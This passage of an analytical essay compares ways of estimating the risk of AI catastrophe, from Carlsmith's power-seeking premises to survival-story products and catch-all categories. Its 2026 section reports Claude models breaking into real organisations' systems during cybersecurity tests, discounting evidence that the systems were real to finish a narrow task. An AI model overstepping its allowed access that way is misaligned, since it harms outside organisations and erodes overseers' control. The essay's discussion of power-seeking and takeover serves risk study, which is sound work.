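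AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, makes plans but isn't strategically aware, because its model of the world covers only the board. A system without strategic awareness might still learn to seek power. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, but both teams learned to take control of movable blocks and ramps. Carlsmith isn't sure how much planning was involved. A far more capable system might accumulate money or computing power because that worked in training, without understanding the power these give it over people.

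A system without strategic awareness could also cause a catastrophe. In that case, premise 1 is false if nobody can build strategically aware systems, or premise 2 is false if nobody has much reason to. This route is within Carlsmith's scope, and his footnote mentions it in general terms. It is probably a small part of the remainder, because a system that doesn't understand power is less likely to foresee a shutdown or hide from the people planning one.

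Systems that don't seek power can also do damage. Carlsmith imagines one that runs an electrical grid and, during certain storms, sends electricity to only one of two towns. He considers this far less dangerous than power-seeking because the system isn't trying to extend or keep its control. But the harm is limited only by the power that people have already given the system. Bales and colleagues mention, for example, that militaries might hand control of drones to AI. A system's lack of interest in gaining power is less reassuring when people have already given it a lot. Carlsmith excludes catastrophes of this sort from his scope.

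### Mistakes by well-meaning AI

If an AI system trying to make money for its owner buys the wrong stock, Carlsmith doesn't call it misaligned, because the mistake was in its beliefs rather than its objective. He applies the same standard to an imaginary paperclip enthusiast called Bob, who builds a machine called Fred to share his goal. Fred counts as fully aligned with Bob as long as it keeps trying to maximize paperclips, even if a misjudgment leads it to kill Bob.

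A well-meaning system could also cause a catastrophe by mistake. It might give good advice for years, so that people let it act on a large scale and stop checking its decisions. Then it misjudges one fact, and the harm is irreversible before anyone can intervene. Carlsmith's estimate leaves this route out because the system never sought power.

The answer changes if the mistake is building another AI. Suppose people find aligned systems easy to build and ask one to design its successor, but the system makes an honest error and the successor turns out to seek power. Carlsmith treats a flaw like this as separate from the alignment of the first system. Premise 3 was false for the human developers, but a power-seeking AI now exists, so a catastrophe it caused would belong to the remainder. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* expects misalignment to grow or shrink as AI takes over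 AI research, and is optimistic that developers can make it shrink.

### A hard case from 2026

In July 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations during cybersecurity tests. Its fuller report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), added a fourth incident. In all four, the testers had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet. The models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards, which is standard in such tests. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt at concealment.

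Judged by the actions alone, this is power-seeking, since Carlsmith's examples include hacking and breaking out of a contained environment. But his definition also requires the fault to lie in the system's objectives. If the models had sincerely and reasonably believed what the testers told them, they would have been more like the unlucky stock trader.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published after the first three disclosures, however, attributes the incidents to poor operational security and two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to take harmful actions for a narrow task. Ignoring evidence because it would interrupt the task isn't an ordinary factual error, since a system that cared enough about not breaking into real computers would have stopped to check. So the fault seems to lie at least partly in what the models were trying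 to do and how hard they were trying to do it.

Carlsmith argues that AI systems will seek power as a means to other goals, so it matters little to his argument that the models sought access only to finish an assigned task. How the models respond to correction matters more. One of his footnotes describes a robot police officer that pins down the wrong person but otherwise remains willing to follow human instructions. He offers it as a case of misaligned power-seeking that isn't especially worrying, and the four incidents look closer to that case than to a bid for control.

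Recklessness can therefore satisfy premise 4 if it does enough damage, but it fits premise 5 poorly, because that premise requires power-seeking to grow until people have permanently lost control. A reckless system that stops when told to won't reach that point, though it could do something irreversible first. It is debatable whether such a catastrophe would "center on" power-seeking, as Carlsmith's scope requires, when the system sought only access and the catastrophe came from the damage it did. A reckless system that also ignored a shutdown order would fit his premises much better.

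The behavior can also occur without a configuration error. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. But when Anthropic searched about 481 million of its own transcripts, 9.2 million of which showed possible signs of internet access, it found no further cases as serious as its four.

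### New routes and finer descriptions

Most of the dangers that the premises in Carlsmith's 2021 report miss had been described before the papers that made them well known, such as Kasirzadeh's in 2024 and that of Kulveit and colleagues in 2025. Carlsmith himself cites *What failure looks like* (2019), in which the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes, among other things, a slow loss of human influence. He also cites a 2020 paper by Andrew Critch and David Krueger on the risks of many people delegating to many AI systems, though he says he disagrees with Critch about making this the main focus. Bales and colleagues wrote a year before *Gradual Disempowerment* that people might voluntarily give up significant power to AI because it is useful. Kasirzadeh lists several authors who had already moved beyond the decisive view, and presents her paper as developing a neglected position.

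The later papers mostly added mechanisms, such as how public support for the unemployed could make people dependent on the state. Such detail can raise a reader's estimate by making a vague worry easier to believe, or lower it by giving critics like Jedlička specific claims to dispute.

Asking whether the same precaution would block both routes helps distinguish a new route from a more detailed description of an old one. Spare capacity and well-protected power grids might prevent the collapse that Kasirzadeh describes, but they would do little against gradual disempowerment, which could proceed while the economy thrived. These are therefore different routes, although *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) puts both under "gradual loss of control".

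By contrast, *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* says that if AI turns out badly, the most likely cause is a "hot mess" of many factors. In its example, job losses, public backlash, a terrorist attack and a secret arms race end with one country striking first. This is largely Kasirzadeh's mechanism with a different trigger, so adding a separate probability for each would count many of the same futures twice.

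The longer list of routes is weak evidence about whether Carlsmith's allowance of one or two percentage points was too small, because the two best-known later routes lie outside his scope. Most of the routes that the allowance does cover are ones he had mentioned or ones that follow closely from his definitions. The newer papers matter more to readers who take his figure as the risk from AI in general.

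## Estimates built from the ways humanity could survive

Any list of routes to catastrophe may leave one out. *AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) instead lists the ways humanity could survive AI, estimates the chance that all of them fail, and treats the result as the probability that AI destroys humanity. This method doesn't require saying whether the destruction would come from weapons, an engineered virus or a gradual loss of economic power. But if humanity could also survive in a way that isn't on the list, the estimate is too high.

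### Two premises and four stories

The method begins with a two-premise argument: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false. Cappelen and colleagues describe two ways for each premise to fail, which gives four survival stories:

- Technical plateau: the science is too hard, so AI never becomes extremely powerful.
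- Cultural plateau: humanity bans the research that would make AI extremely powerful.
- Alignment: extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- Oversight: some extremely powerful systems do have destructive goals, but people reliably detect and disable them.

"Destroying humanity" covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts thousands of years, and a loss of autonomy so severe that people can no longer make meaningful choices. It doesn't cover a world in which AI holds political power but leaves people largely free in their personal lives. "Extremely powerful" means capable of threatening humanity's survival in this sense. Superintelligence might not be necessary, since millions of human-level systems controlling much of the economy and many weapons could be enough.

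The estimate covers a few thousand years, which makes every survival story harder to believe. Shortages of training data might hold AI back for decades, but probably not for millennia. Accidents can turn people against a technology, as the Hindenburg disaster did with airships, but the paper concedes that none of its examples has shaped a technology for a thousand years. Oversight would have to be nearly perfect, because small risks accumulate. If the chance of a fatal failure were 0.1% a year, humanity would have about a 14% chance of lasting 2,000 years.

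Alignment is less demanding in one respect, because AI only has to lack any reason to destroy people, not love them. It might care only about obscure mathematics, or leave to explore space. According to the paper, such indifference probably wouldn't last, because companies have no use for an AI that ignores them and would go back to building ones they can exploit.

### Multiplying the failures

Cappelen and colleagues compare the four stories to four weighted coins. Humanity flips the first, and survives if it lands heads. If it lands tails, humanity flips the next, and four tails in a row mean destruction. Write s₁ to s₄ for the chance that each story succeeds if the earlier ones have failed. Then:

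P(destruction) = (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)(1 − s₃)(1 − s₄)

They try this with five imaginary people:

| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.88% |
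| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.61% |

Differences of opinion about each story compound. The strong optimist gives each story nine times the chance that the pessimist does, and ends up with a probability of destruction 6,561 times smaller. The paper mistakenly applies that ratio to their chances of survival, which are 99.99% and 34% and differ only by a factor of about three. The paper also describes a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance, and it gives a range of roughly 24% to 81% for the resulting probability of destruction. The lower end should be 32%, since 0.75⁴ = 0.316.

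The authors commit only to a significant risk, "say at least 5%", and none of these rows is their own forecast. They argue that even someone who gives the two plateaus a combined chance of 80% is left with a 20% chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the total risk no higher than 5%, that person must think alignment or oversight would then succeed at least 75% of the time. They think such confidence is hard to justify, given the problems each story faces.

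### Why the product is an upper bound

Dung (2025), in *Estimating the probability of AI existential catastrophe*, likes the method but disputes what the product measures. His argument runs as follows:

1. The product equals the risk only if the four stories cover every future in which AI doesn't destroy humanity.
2. The list may be incomplete. If so, the method counts some futures as destroyed in which humanity survives, and the product is an upper bound on the risk.
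3. Arguments that list the steps to destruction have the opposite weakness. They miss destruction by other routes, so they give a lower bound, as Carlsmith acknowledges about his own.
4. The two methods should therefore be used together, to find a range that contains the true risk.

Both kinds of estimate multiply a series of conditional probabilities, but they err in opposite directions. The steps in a chain are together sufficient for catastrophe, but catastrophe could also happen without them. The survival stories must all fail for catastrophe to happen, but humanity might still survive even if they do.

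Step 2 weakens the paper's claim of "at least 5%", because an upper bound can't support a minimum. The moderate optimist's 6.25% drops to 5% if some unlisted story saves humanity in a fifth of the futures where all four listed stories fail. Dung's own bounds, like Carlsmith's, hold only if their input probabilities are right.

### Many competing AIs

Dung's example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AI systems, none able to take over because the others would stop it. Development never stops, so neither plateau applies. Many or even all of the systems could be misaligned, and humans might have no control over any of them. He compares this to why no human has yet caused an existential catastrophe. No individual is capable of it, and large groups that want to kill or permanently suppress everyone else have trouble coordinating.

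Cappelen and colleagues' original paper briefly mentions this case, in which misaligned AIs fail to destroy humanity because they are in stable conflict with one another, and calls it a limiting case of oversight. Dung thinks the label fits poorly because oversight is supposed to mean that *people* detect and disable dangerous systems. The label matters because the paper's main arguments against oversight concern fallible human supervisors and shutdown switches, which have little to do with a balance of power among machines. Someone who reads those arguments and gives oversight a 10% chance may not have considered such a balance.

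However, the AI systems in this example could prevent each other from taking over without protecting people. As Carlsmith's comparison suggests, human rivals have kept each other in check for centuries, but this has done little for chimpanzees. Dung's story describes survival only if the balance also leaves people with enough resources and freedom, and he doesn't explain why it would.

*AI Survival Stories - Responses to Critics* (2025) readily accepts a fifth story for worlds with many AIs, but it discusses a narrower version than Dung's, in which aligned AIs restrain misaligned ones. It connects this restraint with research on using weaker AI systems to supervise stronger ones.

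The paper gives a simple model of why many AIs might be safer than one. Suppose a superintelligent AI has a 40% chance of being aligned. If there is only one, humanity has a 40% chance of survival. If there are many, about 40% of them will be aligned, and if they all bargain instead of fighting, the aligned ones can secure about 40% of the resources for humanity. Most people would prefer a guaranteed 40% of the resources to a 40% chance of getting them all. But the paper adds that the AIs might fight, that the misaligned ones might find it easy to destroy humanity anyway, and that aligned systems might be less capable. The model also works only if the AIs' chances of alignment are fairly independent. If companies train them all in similar ways, a flaw in one is likely to be in most of the others.

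It isn't obvious how to fit this fifth story into the calculation, because its probability has to be conditional on the failure of the other four, including alignment. If "alignment fails" means that *every* powerful AI is misaligned, there are no aligned ones to protect anybody and the paper's version of the story has no chance, but if it means only that some are misaligned, the story could have a substantial chance.

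### An entry for everything else

An easy way to make any list of survival stories complete is to add one that covers every other future in which humanity survives. Cappelen and colleagues mention this option in the original paper and leave it as an exercise for the reader.

Dung argues that adding a catch-all entry doesn't solve the problem. A story affects an estimate only if the person making the estimate has considered it, and nobody can judge how likely a set of scenarios is without some concrete idea of what is in it. The catch-all entry contains, by definition, only scenarios that person hasn't thought of. Broadening an existing category has the same drawback. Oversight might be defined to include a balance of power among AIs, but if nobody thought about that balance when choosing the figure for oversight, the figure will still be too low and the estimated risk too high.

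This seems right about completeness, because a definition can't supply information. Dung also assumes that people's figures reflect only what they have explicitly considered. But someone's 40% estimate for oversight may already allow for rescues that nobody has named, as with unlisted safeguards in a chain.

If the objection succeeds, it also applies to chains. Carlsmith's one or two percentage points for other routes to catastrophe are an "everything else" entry, though he had a few examples in mind when he chose the figure. Philosophers of science have long debated whether such catch-alls can have meaningful probabilities.

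In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome, what will be the reason?*, a play-money market on the prediction site Manifold, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky lists 15 ways for things to turn out well, plus an entry for something wonderful that no listed option describes well. In one undated copy of the market, that catch-all entry is at 8%, compared with 1.3% for a balance of power among many AIs that includes humanity. In another undated copy, the catch-all is at 16%. Because the two figures differ so much, they are weak evidence of anything except that traders are willing to put a number on unlisted outcomes. The entry's meaning may also change if someone adds options, according to the page.

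### The friend who misses the party

Cappelen and colleagues accept in principle that their method gives an upper bound, but they doubt that the overestimate is very large. They compare it to estimating whether a friend will come to your party. You list the obvious reasons he might not, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, and use the chance of each to work out the chance that he comes. Your answer is technically an upper bound, because he might stay away for a reason you didn't list. But that would be strange, so your estimate is probably about right. Similarly, they think their stories capture most of the main ways humanity could plausibly survive.

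The comparison depends on experience that nobody has with AI. Hosts have seen many guests fail to turn up and have usually found out why, so a careful host could count how many of the last hundred absences had a cause that wasn't on the list. No one has seen even one civilization survive extremely powerful AI, so no one can count how often survival had an unlisted cause.

A better defense of the list is that the authors built it from a series of either-or divisions. AI either becomes extremely powerful or doesn't. If it does, it either has a destructive goal or doesn't, and if it has one, it either succeeds or fails. Those divisions cover every case, but gaps appear where the authors describe a branch more narrowly than the division requires. For example, AI might fail to destroy humanity because of rival AIs or repeated good luck rather than human oversight. It might also never become powerful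 because investors lose interest, with no scientific barrier and no ban, though the authors say that a case like this could count as either plateau. The unlisted stories are therefore confined to a few identifiable places.

Even if the list captures most of the ways to survive, the error in the estimated *risk* could still be large. The party analogy concerns the share of absences that have an unlisted cause, and the table applies the same idea to survival. It keeps the chance of survival by the four listed stories fixed and supposes that unlisted stories account for a small share of all survival.

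| Share of survival due to unlisted stories | Moderate optimist | Alignment fan | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.25% risk | 21.6% risk | 65.6% risk |
| 1% | 5.3% | 20.8% | 65.3% |
| 5% | 1.3% | 17.5% | 63.8% |
| 10% | impossible | 12.9% | 61.8% |

For the pessimist, the authors are right that the error is small. For the moderate optimist, a 5% share would eliminate almost four-fifths of the risk. Humanity already survives in 93.75% of that person's futures, so a small addition to survival takes a lot out of what remains. (A 10% share is impossible because it would bring total survival to more than 100%.)

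This doesn't show that the moderate optimist's risk is 1.3%. For the risk to be that low, something unlisted would have to rescue humanity in 79% of the futures in which all four listed stories had failed, which is hard to believe. But it does show that the share of survival is the wrong thing to ask about, because the size of the error depends on how often humanity would survive after the listed stories had failed. In the party example, the equivalent question is how often a friend who is well, has no better invitation and has a babysitter still doesn't come.

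### Combining the bounds

Let U be the product of the four failure probabilities, and let u be the chance that an unlisted story saves humanity when all four have failed. The risk is then U(1 − u). On the other side, let L be the product of a chain such as Carlsmith's, and let r be the remainder, so that the risk is L + r. If both products refer to the same catastrophe, the two expressions must be equal:

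U(1 − u) = L + r

An unlisted survival story therefore multiplies the risk by 1 − u. If u is 20%, the risk falls by a fifth. The pessimist's estimate drops 13 percentage points, from 65.6% to 52.5%, and the strong optimist's drops 0.002 points. An unlisted route instead adds the same number of points to any chain, so it matters most when the chain's product is small.

Take someone who accepts the alignment fan's four figures and also Carlsmith's six. For this person, U is 21.6% and L is 5.1%, so the risk should be somewhere between them. The equation shows how the two unknowns limit each other:

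| Chance that something unlisted saves humanity (u) | Risk | Risk outside Carlsmith's six premises (r) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21.6% | 16.5 points |
| 25% | 16.2% | 11.1 points |
| 50% | 10.8% | 5.7 points |
| About 76% | 5.1% | 0 points |

Carlsmith's allowance of one or two percentage points would bring the total to 6.1 or 7.1%. To agree with that total, the alignment fan would have to believe that humanity survives through some unlisted story in about 70% of the futures in which all four listed stories fail. Someone who finds 70% far too high should conclude that either the allowance is too small or the alignment fan's four figures are too pessimistic.

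A third possibility is that much of the 16.5 points consists of catastrophes that Carlsmith excludes on purpose. He considers only power-seeking AI before 2070, while Cappelen and colleagues consider any destruction by AI over thousands of years. This difference mostly doesn't invalidate the range, because a minimum for a narrow category of catastrophe is also a minimum for any wider category that contains it. It would be a mistake to use a chain for all AI catastrophes over thousands of years as the minimum and survival stories for power-seeking AI before 2070 as the maximum. The definitions of catastrophe also need to match. Carlsmith might count a world in which AI rules but people live freely as a catastrophe, while Cappelen and colleagues would count it as survival.

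A narrow range of estimates is not necessarily precise. Carlsmith's 5.1% and the moderate optimist's 6.25% are only about a percentage point apart because two sets of very rough figures happen to give similar products. Dung hopes that examining additional concrete scenarios on both sides will make estimates more precise. Each added survival story lowers the maximum and each added route to catastrophe raises the minimum, provided that the additions don't overlap with those already counted and their probabilities are about right.

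Sometimes the bounds cross, as when the strong optimist's maximum of 0.01% falls far below Carlsmith's minimum of 5.1%. Dung points out that a conflict like this shows that at least one of the estimates is wrong, which makes it a useful test. Incomplete lists can't explain the conflict, because adding unlisted routes would raise the minimum further and adding unlisted survival stories would lower the maximum further. The error must be in the probabilities themselves or in a mismatch between the two definitions of catastrophe.

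This comparison is most informative when one person makes both estimates. If an optimist's maximum is below a pessimist's minimum, that only shows they disagree, which they already knew. If one person's maximum is below their own minimum, that person's beliefs can't all be true. Finding the maximum above the minimum shows much less, since two badly mistaken figures can still be in the right order.

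### When a survival story succeeds and humanity doesn't

The upper bound also requires that a successful survival story prevent the catastrophe. Vredenburgh (2025) questions this in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, drawing on Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulating harms. A technical plateau wouldn't prevent a collapse from such harms if weaker AI systems were already in use everywhere.

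Such cases would add to the risk. The alignment fan expects at least one of the four stories to succeed in 784 of 1,000 futures. If AI destroyed humanity anyway in 2% of those, there would be about 16 more catastrophes, raising the risk from 21.6% to 23.2%. For the moderate optimist, it would rise from 6.25% to 8.1%. The product would no longer be an upper limit on the risk, and optimists would have to correct it most because they give the stories the highest chance of succeeding.

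Cappelen and colleagues reply that their definitions already cover this case. If fairly weak AI systems led to extinction over hundreds of years, those systems were powerful enough to destroy humanity, so there was no technical plateau. This keeps the upper bound logically valid, but it has the same drawback as Dung's "everything else" entry. Someone who gives technical plateau a 50% chance is probably estimating the chance that researchers will hit a scientific barrier. The definition also requires that they hit it before AI can destroy humanity even slowly, so the probability should be lower.

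Vredenburgh also thinks that accumulating harms make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues hope that an accident might frighten governments into one. But Vredenburgh notes that before a financial crisis, banks can run down their reserves for decades and still absorb ordinary shocks by borrowing from each other, so nothing prompts stricter rules. By the time the danger is visible, the system may be close to collapse. Anyone persuaded by this argument should lower the figure for cultural plateau too. She suggests testing society's resilience to AI regularly, as central banks now do with stress tests.

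### Which outcome needs the argument

The commentators disagree about what the method presumes. Vredenburgh reads it as an instruction to start by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, and then to look for outcomes in which something saves it. The original paper partly supports this reading, since it says that focusing on survival "puts the burden of proof on risk-skeptics". Dung draws the opposite lesson, that neither side can treat its view as true until someone refutes it, because it is hard to argue convincingly for either doom or survival.

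Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, suspects that the authors assume a "default path" to destruction. They argue that AI systems will have goals that conflict with human goals. Svarc responds that nation-states also have conflicting goals, and nobody concludes from this alone that they will wipe out humanity. He wants a concrete mechanism by which conflict leads to destruction. The authors reply that they never claimed alignment would fail, only that these problems make success less likely. They add that states are deterred partly by the damage their rivals could do, and that humanity might be unable to threaten a much more powerful AI.

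The multiplication itself favors neither side, since the strong optimist uses the same formula as the pessimist and gets one in ten thousand. The presumption is in how futures that nobody has described are counted. This method counts humanity as destroyed when all four stories fail, while a probability chain counts humanity as safe when any step fails, and neither requires an account of how that outcome comes about. Dung's range assigns the undescribed futures to neither outcome, which is why it can be so wide. Anyone who needs a single number has to divide them between the two outcomes, and the range doesn't indicate how.

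## How published estimates record unlisted routes

Authors who publish a single number often don't say how they accounted for unlisted routes. Carlsmith makes an allowance for them by hand, which readers can at least see. Other authors leave unlisted routes out, give them a separate entry, or define their categories so broadly that no route can fall outside them.

### No entry at all

"P(doom)" is shorthand for the probability that AI destroys humanity or its future. Robins (2025), in *My P(doom) is 2.76%. Here's Why*, starts from a list of 11 claims by Liron Shapira, of the newsletter AI Doom Debates. Shapira thinks anyone who doesn't expect doom must accept at least one of them. Robins gives nine of the claims a probability and skips the other two, treating one as a repeat and the other as mostly irrelevant.

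| Claim | Probability |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence (AGI) won't arrive by 2040 | 15% |
| AI can't go far beyond human intelligence | 1% |
| AI won't be a physical threat | 1% |
| Intelligence yields moral goodness | 30% |
| People will identify and stop a misaligned AGI | 20% |
| The most powerful AI won't try to conquer the universe | 50% |
| People can align superintelligent AI | 20% |
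| Aligned superintelligence will lead to a good future | 80% |
| Misaligned superintelligence will spare humanity | 1% |

If doom required all nine claims to be false, multiplying their probabilities of being false would give a risk of 3.7%. Robins combines them in a flowchart instead and gets 30.63%. His figures fit a flowchart with two routes to doom, both of which start with an 84% chance that superintelligence arrives. In 28% of the futures where it arrives, it is hostile, and it then destroys humanity unless people stop it, it poses no physical threat, or it spares them. This route contributes 18.5 percentage points. In the other 72%, superintelligence is harmless or aligned, but a good future still fails to follow in a fifth of these cases, which adds 12.1 points.

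Robins has no "other" entry, but that last fifth serves much the same purpose. He mentions permanent dictatorship and war between rival superintelligences, calls the war too speculative to comment on, and admits that the 80% is "based on nothing but vibes". He makes no similar allowance for the 16% of futures without superintelligence. If AI caused a catastrophe in 5% of those futures, perhaps through a collapse like the one Kasirzadeh describes, his baseline would rise by 0.8 percentage points.

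Robins then lowers the baseline for three reasons: past predictions of doom have failed, superforecasters give very low estimates, and AI developers and governments are carrying on. He gives each reason a Bayes factor, a measure of how strongly a piece of evidence favors a hypothesis, and multiplies the baseline by all three to get 2.76% (0.3063 × 0.75 × 0.2 × 0.6). But Bayes factors should be applied to odds rather than probabilities, which would give 3.8%. His method also can't produce a figure above 9%, even from a baseline of 100%, as one commenter noticed.

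After these adjustments, 2.76% is no longer a product to which a reader can simply add a remainder, because superforecasters and developers have views about the total danger, not about Robins's two routes. Adding five percentage points of unlisted risk at the end would raise the estimate by five points, but adding them to the baseline would raise it by less than half a point. The superforecasters' question was also narrower than Robins's. As commenters on the post pointed out, it counted only extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, so it excluded a case in which AI took all power but kept a large human population alive.

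### A line for the unforeseen

In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) sorts the threats to humanity's future into four classes, which run from sudden extinction to a slow loss of everything people value. He includes "something unforeseen" in each class, writing that "we need a catch-all category." The classes cover nuclear war, asteroids and nanotechnology as well as AI.

Bostrom ranks these entries but attaches no numbers to them. The unforeseen comes seventh among his 11 causes of sudden extinction, which are in rough order of probability. It is below badly programmed superintelligence, which is fourth, and above physics disasters and asteroids. It comes last in the other three classes. He offers the ranking of extinction causes mainly as a basis for discussion. He also keeps the catch-all for real unknowns and names the hazards he dropped as too unlikely, such as supervolcanoes and gamma-ray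 bursts, so a volcanologist, for example, can dispute a specific judgment.

He thinks it would be misguided to put the total risk of existential disaster below 25%, but a reader can't calculate that total from the list. He explains that one way to estimate humanity's chances is to assign a probability to every way of failing and subtract the sum from one. That method also requires a probability for the catch-alls.

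Toby Ord included unlisted risks in his estimates in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. According to *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, he put the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next 100 years at about 1 in 30 from "unforeseen" human-caused risks and about 1 in 50 from "other" human-caused risks. He gave unaligned AI 1 in 10, engineered pandemics 1 in 30, and nuclear war and climate change 1 in 1,000 each. His total is 1 in 6, so unforeseen risks make up about a fifth of it.

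The "other" line groups five risks that Ord discusses by name: dystopias, nanotechnology, microbes brought back from other planets, aliens and radical scientific experiments. It isn't a catch-all, despite its name. Counting both lines as "things nobody has thought of" would overstate the allowance for such things by more than half.

Neither line shows how much of the danger comes from AI, and it is also unclear what the AI line covers. The post on Ord's estimates describes five kinds of AI catastrophe, including misuse and honest mistakes by AI, and its author couldn't tell which of them the 1 in 10 includes. Ord explained the figure in *#72*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020). He sees about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century and, if they do, a 20% chance that humanity loses control of its future. The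 20% is broad enough to include ways of losing control that nobody has foreseen. It doesn't cover a catastrophe from weaker AI, which might belong under dystopias, under unforeseen risks, or nowhere in the table.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that the table contains his own subjective estimates, which he keeps separate from the scientific figures in the book. He expects unforeseen risks because people discovered many of the known ones only in the last hundred years, and he sees no particular sign that there are few left to discover. But he says each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low, which puts his estimate for unforeseen risks anywhere from about 1% to 10%.

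It is easier to put an upper limit on the risk from natural hazards, including undiscovered ones, than on the risk from new technologies, because humanity has a long record of surviving natural hazards. Humanity has existed for about 2,000 centuries, and at a 1% risk of extinction per century, its chance of lasting that long would have been about one in 500 million.

A catch-all is also awkward to update. *The Precipice revisited* (Ord, 2024) reviews four named risks: climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and AI. New evidence about nuclear arsenals bears directly on the entry for nuclear war. But when someone discovers a new danger, it moves from the catch-all to its own entry. The catch-all should then shrink, unless the discovery suggests that many more dangers remain undiscovered.

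### An option in a survey

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked about AI alone. In August 2020 they sent a survey to 135 AI safety and governance researchers, and 75 responded. The researchers had to suppose that AI had led to an existential catastrophe, and then say how likely it was that each of these scenarios had occurred:

- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
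- Several AI systems accidentally learn to seek influence, and people lose all control over the future or die out.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and people lose some of their influence for good.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans catastrophic.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.
- Other scenarios.

"Other scenarios" had the highest estimates, with a median of 20% and a mean of 25%. The five named scenarios had medians of 10 to 12.5% and means of 15 to 18%.

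These shares assume that a catastrophe has happened, so they don't give an absolute risk, but they do give a multiplier. If a share s of all AI catastrophes lies outside the named scenarios, the total risk is the named risk divided by 1 − s. With s at 25%, a combined risk of 6% for the five named scenarios implies a total of 8%. The same multiplier shouldn't be applied to Carlsmith's 5%, because the survey's named scenarios include war and misuse, which he excludes, and its descriptions of the misalignment scenarios differ from his.

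It's also uncertain how much of the 25% is really unlisted. Some respondents described the scenarios they had in mind. Most of these had no public write-up and weren't listed in the survey, though the respondents knew of them. At least a few were variations on the named scenarios. The definition of an AI catastrophe was also very broad. In the comments on *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, a reader asked about a nuclear war that aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built it in time. The surveyors had meant to include such cases, but conceded that they should have made this clear. Some of the "other" share may therefore come from catastrophes that happen because aligned AI wasn't built in time.

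Clarke mentioned in another comment that the survey asked people not to estimate any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour. The rule is sensible for war or misuse, but nobody can meet the one-hour minimum for scenarios they have never thought of. The median respondent's confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 to 6, where 0 meant answering at random.

### Splitting by yes or no

A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research program, tried to avoid the leftover category altogether. Herrington, in *We made a map of the doom debate*, describes the result, an online tree in which every branch divides into a condition and its negation. If E is the catastrophe and A is any condition, then:

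P(E) = P(A) × P(E | A) + P(not A) × P(E | not A)

A probability chain keeps the first term and drops the second. The tree keeps both at each of its four splits:

1. Does AI make the catastrophe more likely, or not?
2. If it does, does most of the danger come from a single AI or from several?
3. If from a single AI, does it have an internal model of the danger it is causing? A simple missile-detection system with the power to retaliate wouldn't.
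4. If it has such a model, does it expect the catastrophe, or does it cause one by mistake?

Users fill in their own probabilities. With numbers invented for illustration, the five end branches might look like this:

| End branch | Share of futures | Chance of catastrophe | Points of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI doesn't make catastrophe more likely | 40% | 2% | 0.8 |
| Several AIs | 30% | 10% | 3.0 |
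| One AI without an internal model | 6% | 5% | 0.3 |
| One AI that doesn't expect the catastrophe | 12% | 10% | 1.2 |
| One AI that expects the catastrophe | 12% | 50% | 6.0 |
| Total | 100% | | 11.3 |

The shares add up to 100%, so there is no remainder. Adding more splits doesn't lower the total. When every value is at 50%, the site's reset setting, the total is 50%, while a six-step chain with 50% at every step gives 1.6%.

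The chances of catastrophe now include the unlisted routes, so Dung's objection to a defined "everything else" also applies here. Someone who has never heard of gradual disempowerment might enter 6% instead of 10% in the row for several AIs, and the tree would look just as complete.

Another problem with the tree's first split is that it sorts futures, not catastrophes. If AI prevents several pandemics and then causes a disaster, that disaster belongs in the first row as long as AI reduced the danger overall. An ordinary nuclear war belongs in one of the other rows if it happens in a future where AI has made catastrophe more likely. So the last four rows don't add up to the risk from AI. Herrington admits that the split is hard to define precisely and that the team debated it several times.

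While trying to separate the tree's branches, the team realized they had been assuming that a dangerous AI intends the disaster it causes. They had barely considered the route in which a powerful, otherwise aligned AI causes one by mistake, and they now think this route significantly more likely than before. The post on Ord's estimates had already included it among its five kinds of AI catastrophe, but the splits led the team to it without anyone having to remember that list.

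Several readers disliked the choice of splits. One thought it basically irrelevant whether a superintelligent AI has a model of the catastrophe, and wanted questions about how fast AI will improve, whether current alignment techniques will keep working and whether governments will take the risk seriously. Another cared most about a treaty banning dangerous AI and about how hard alignment is. Herrington replied that some parts of a structure meant for everybody will be meaningless to some people and essential to others.

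The complaints matter because a split can easily cover every possible future without being useful. A split on whether it rains in Oxford on January 1, 2040 would also cover them all. A useful split separates futures with very different risks or makes people think of routes they would otherwise forget, and readers can reasonably disagree about which splits do that.

### "Other" obstacles

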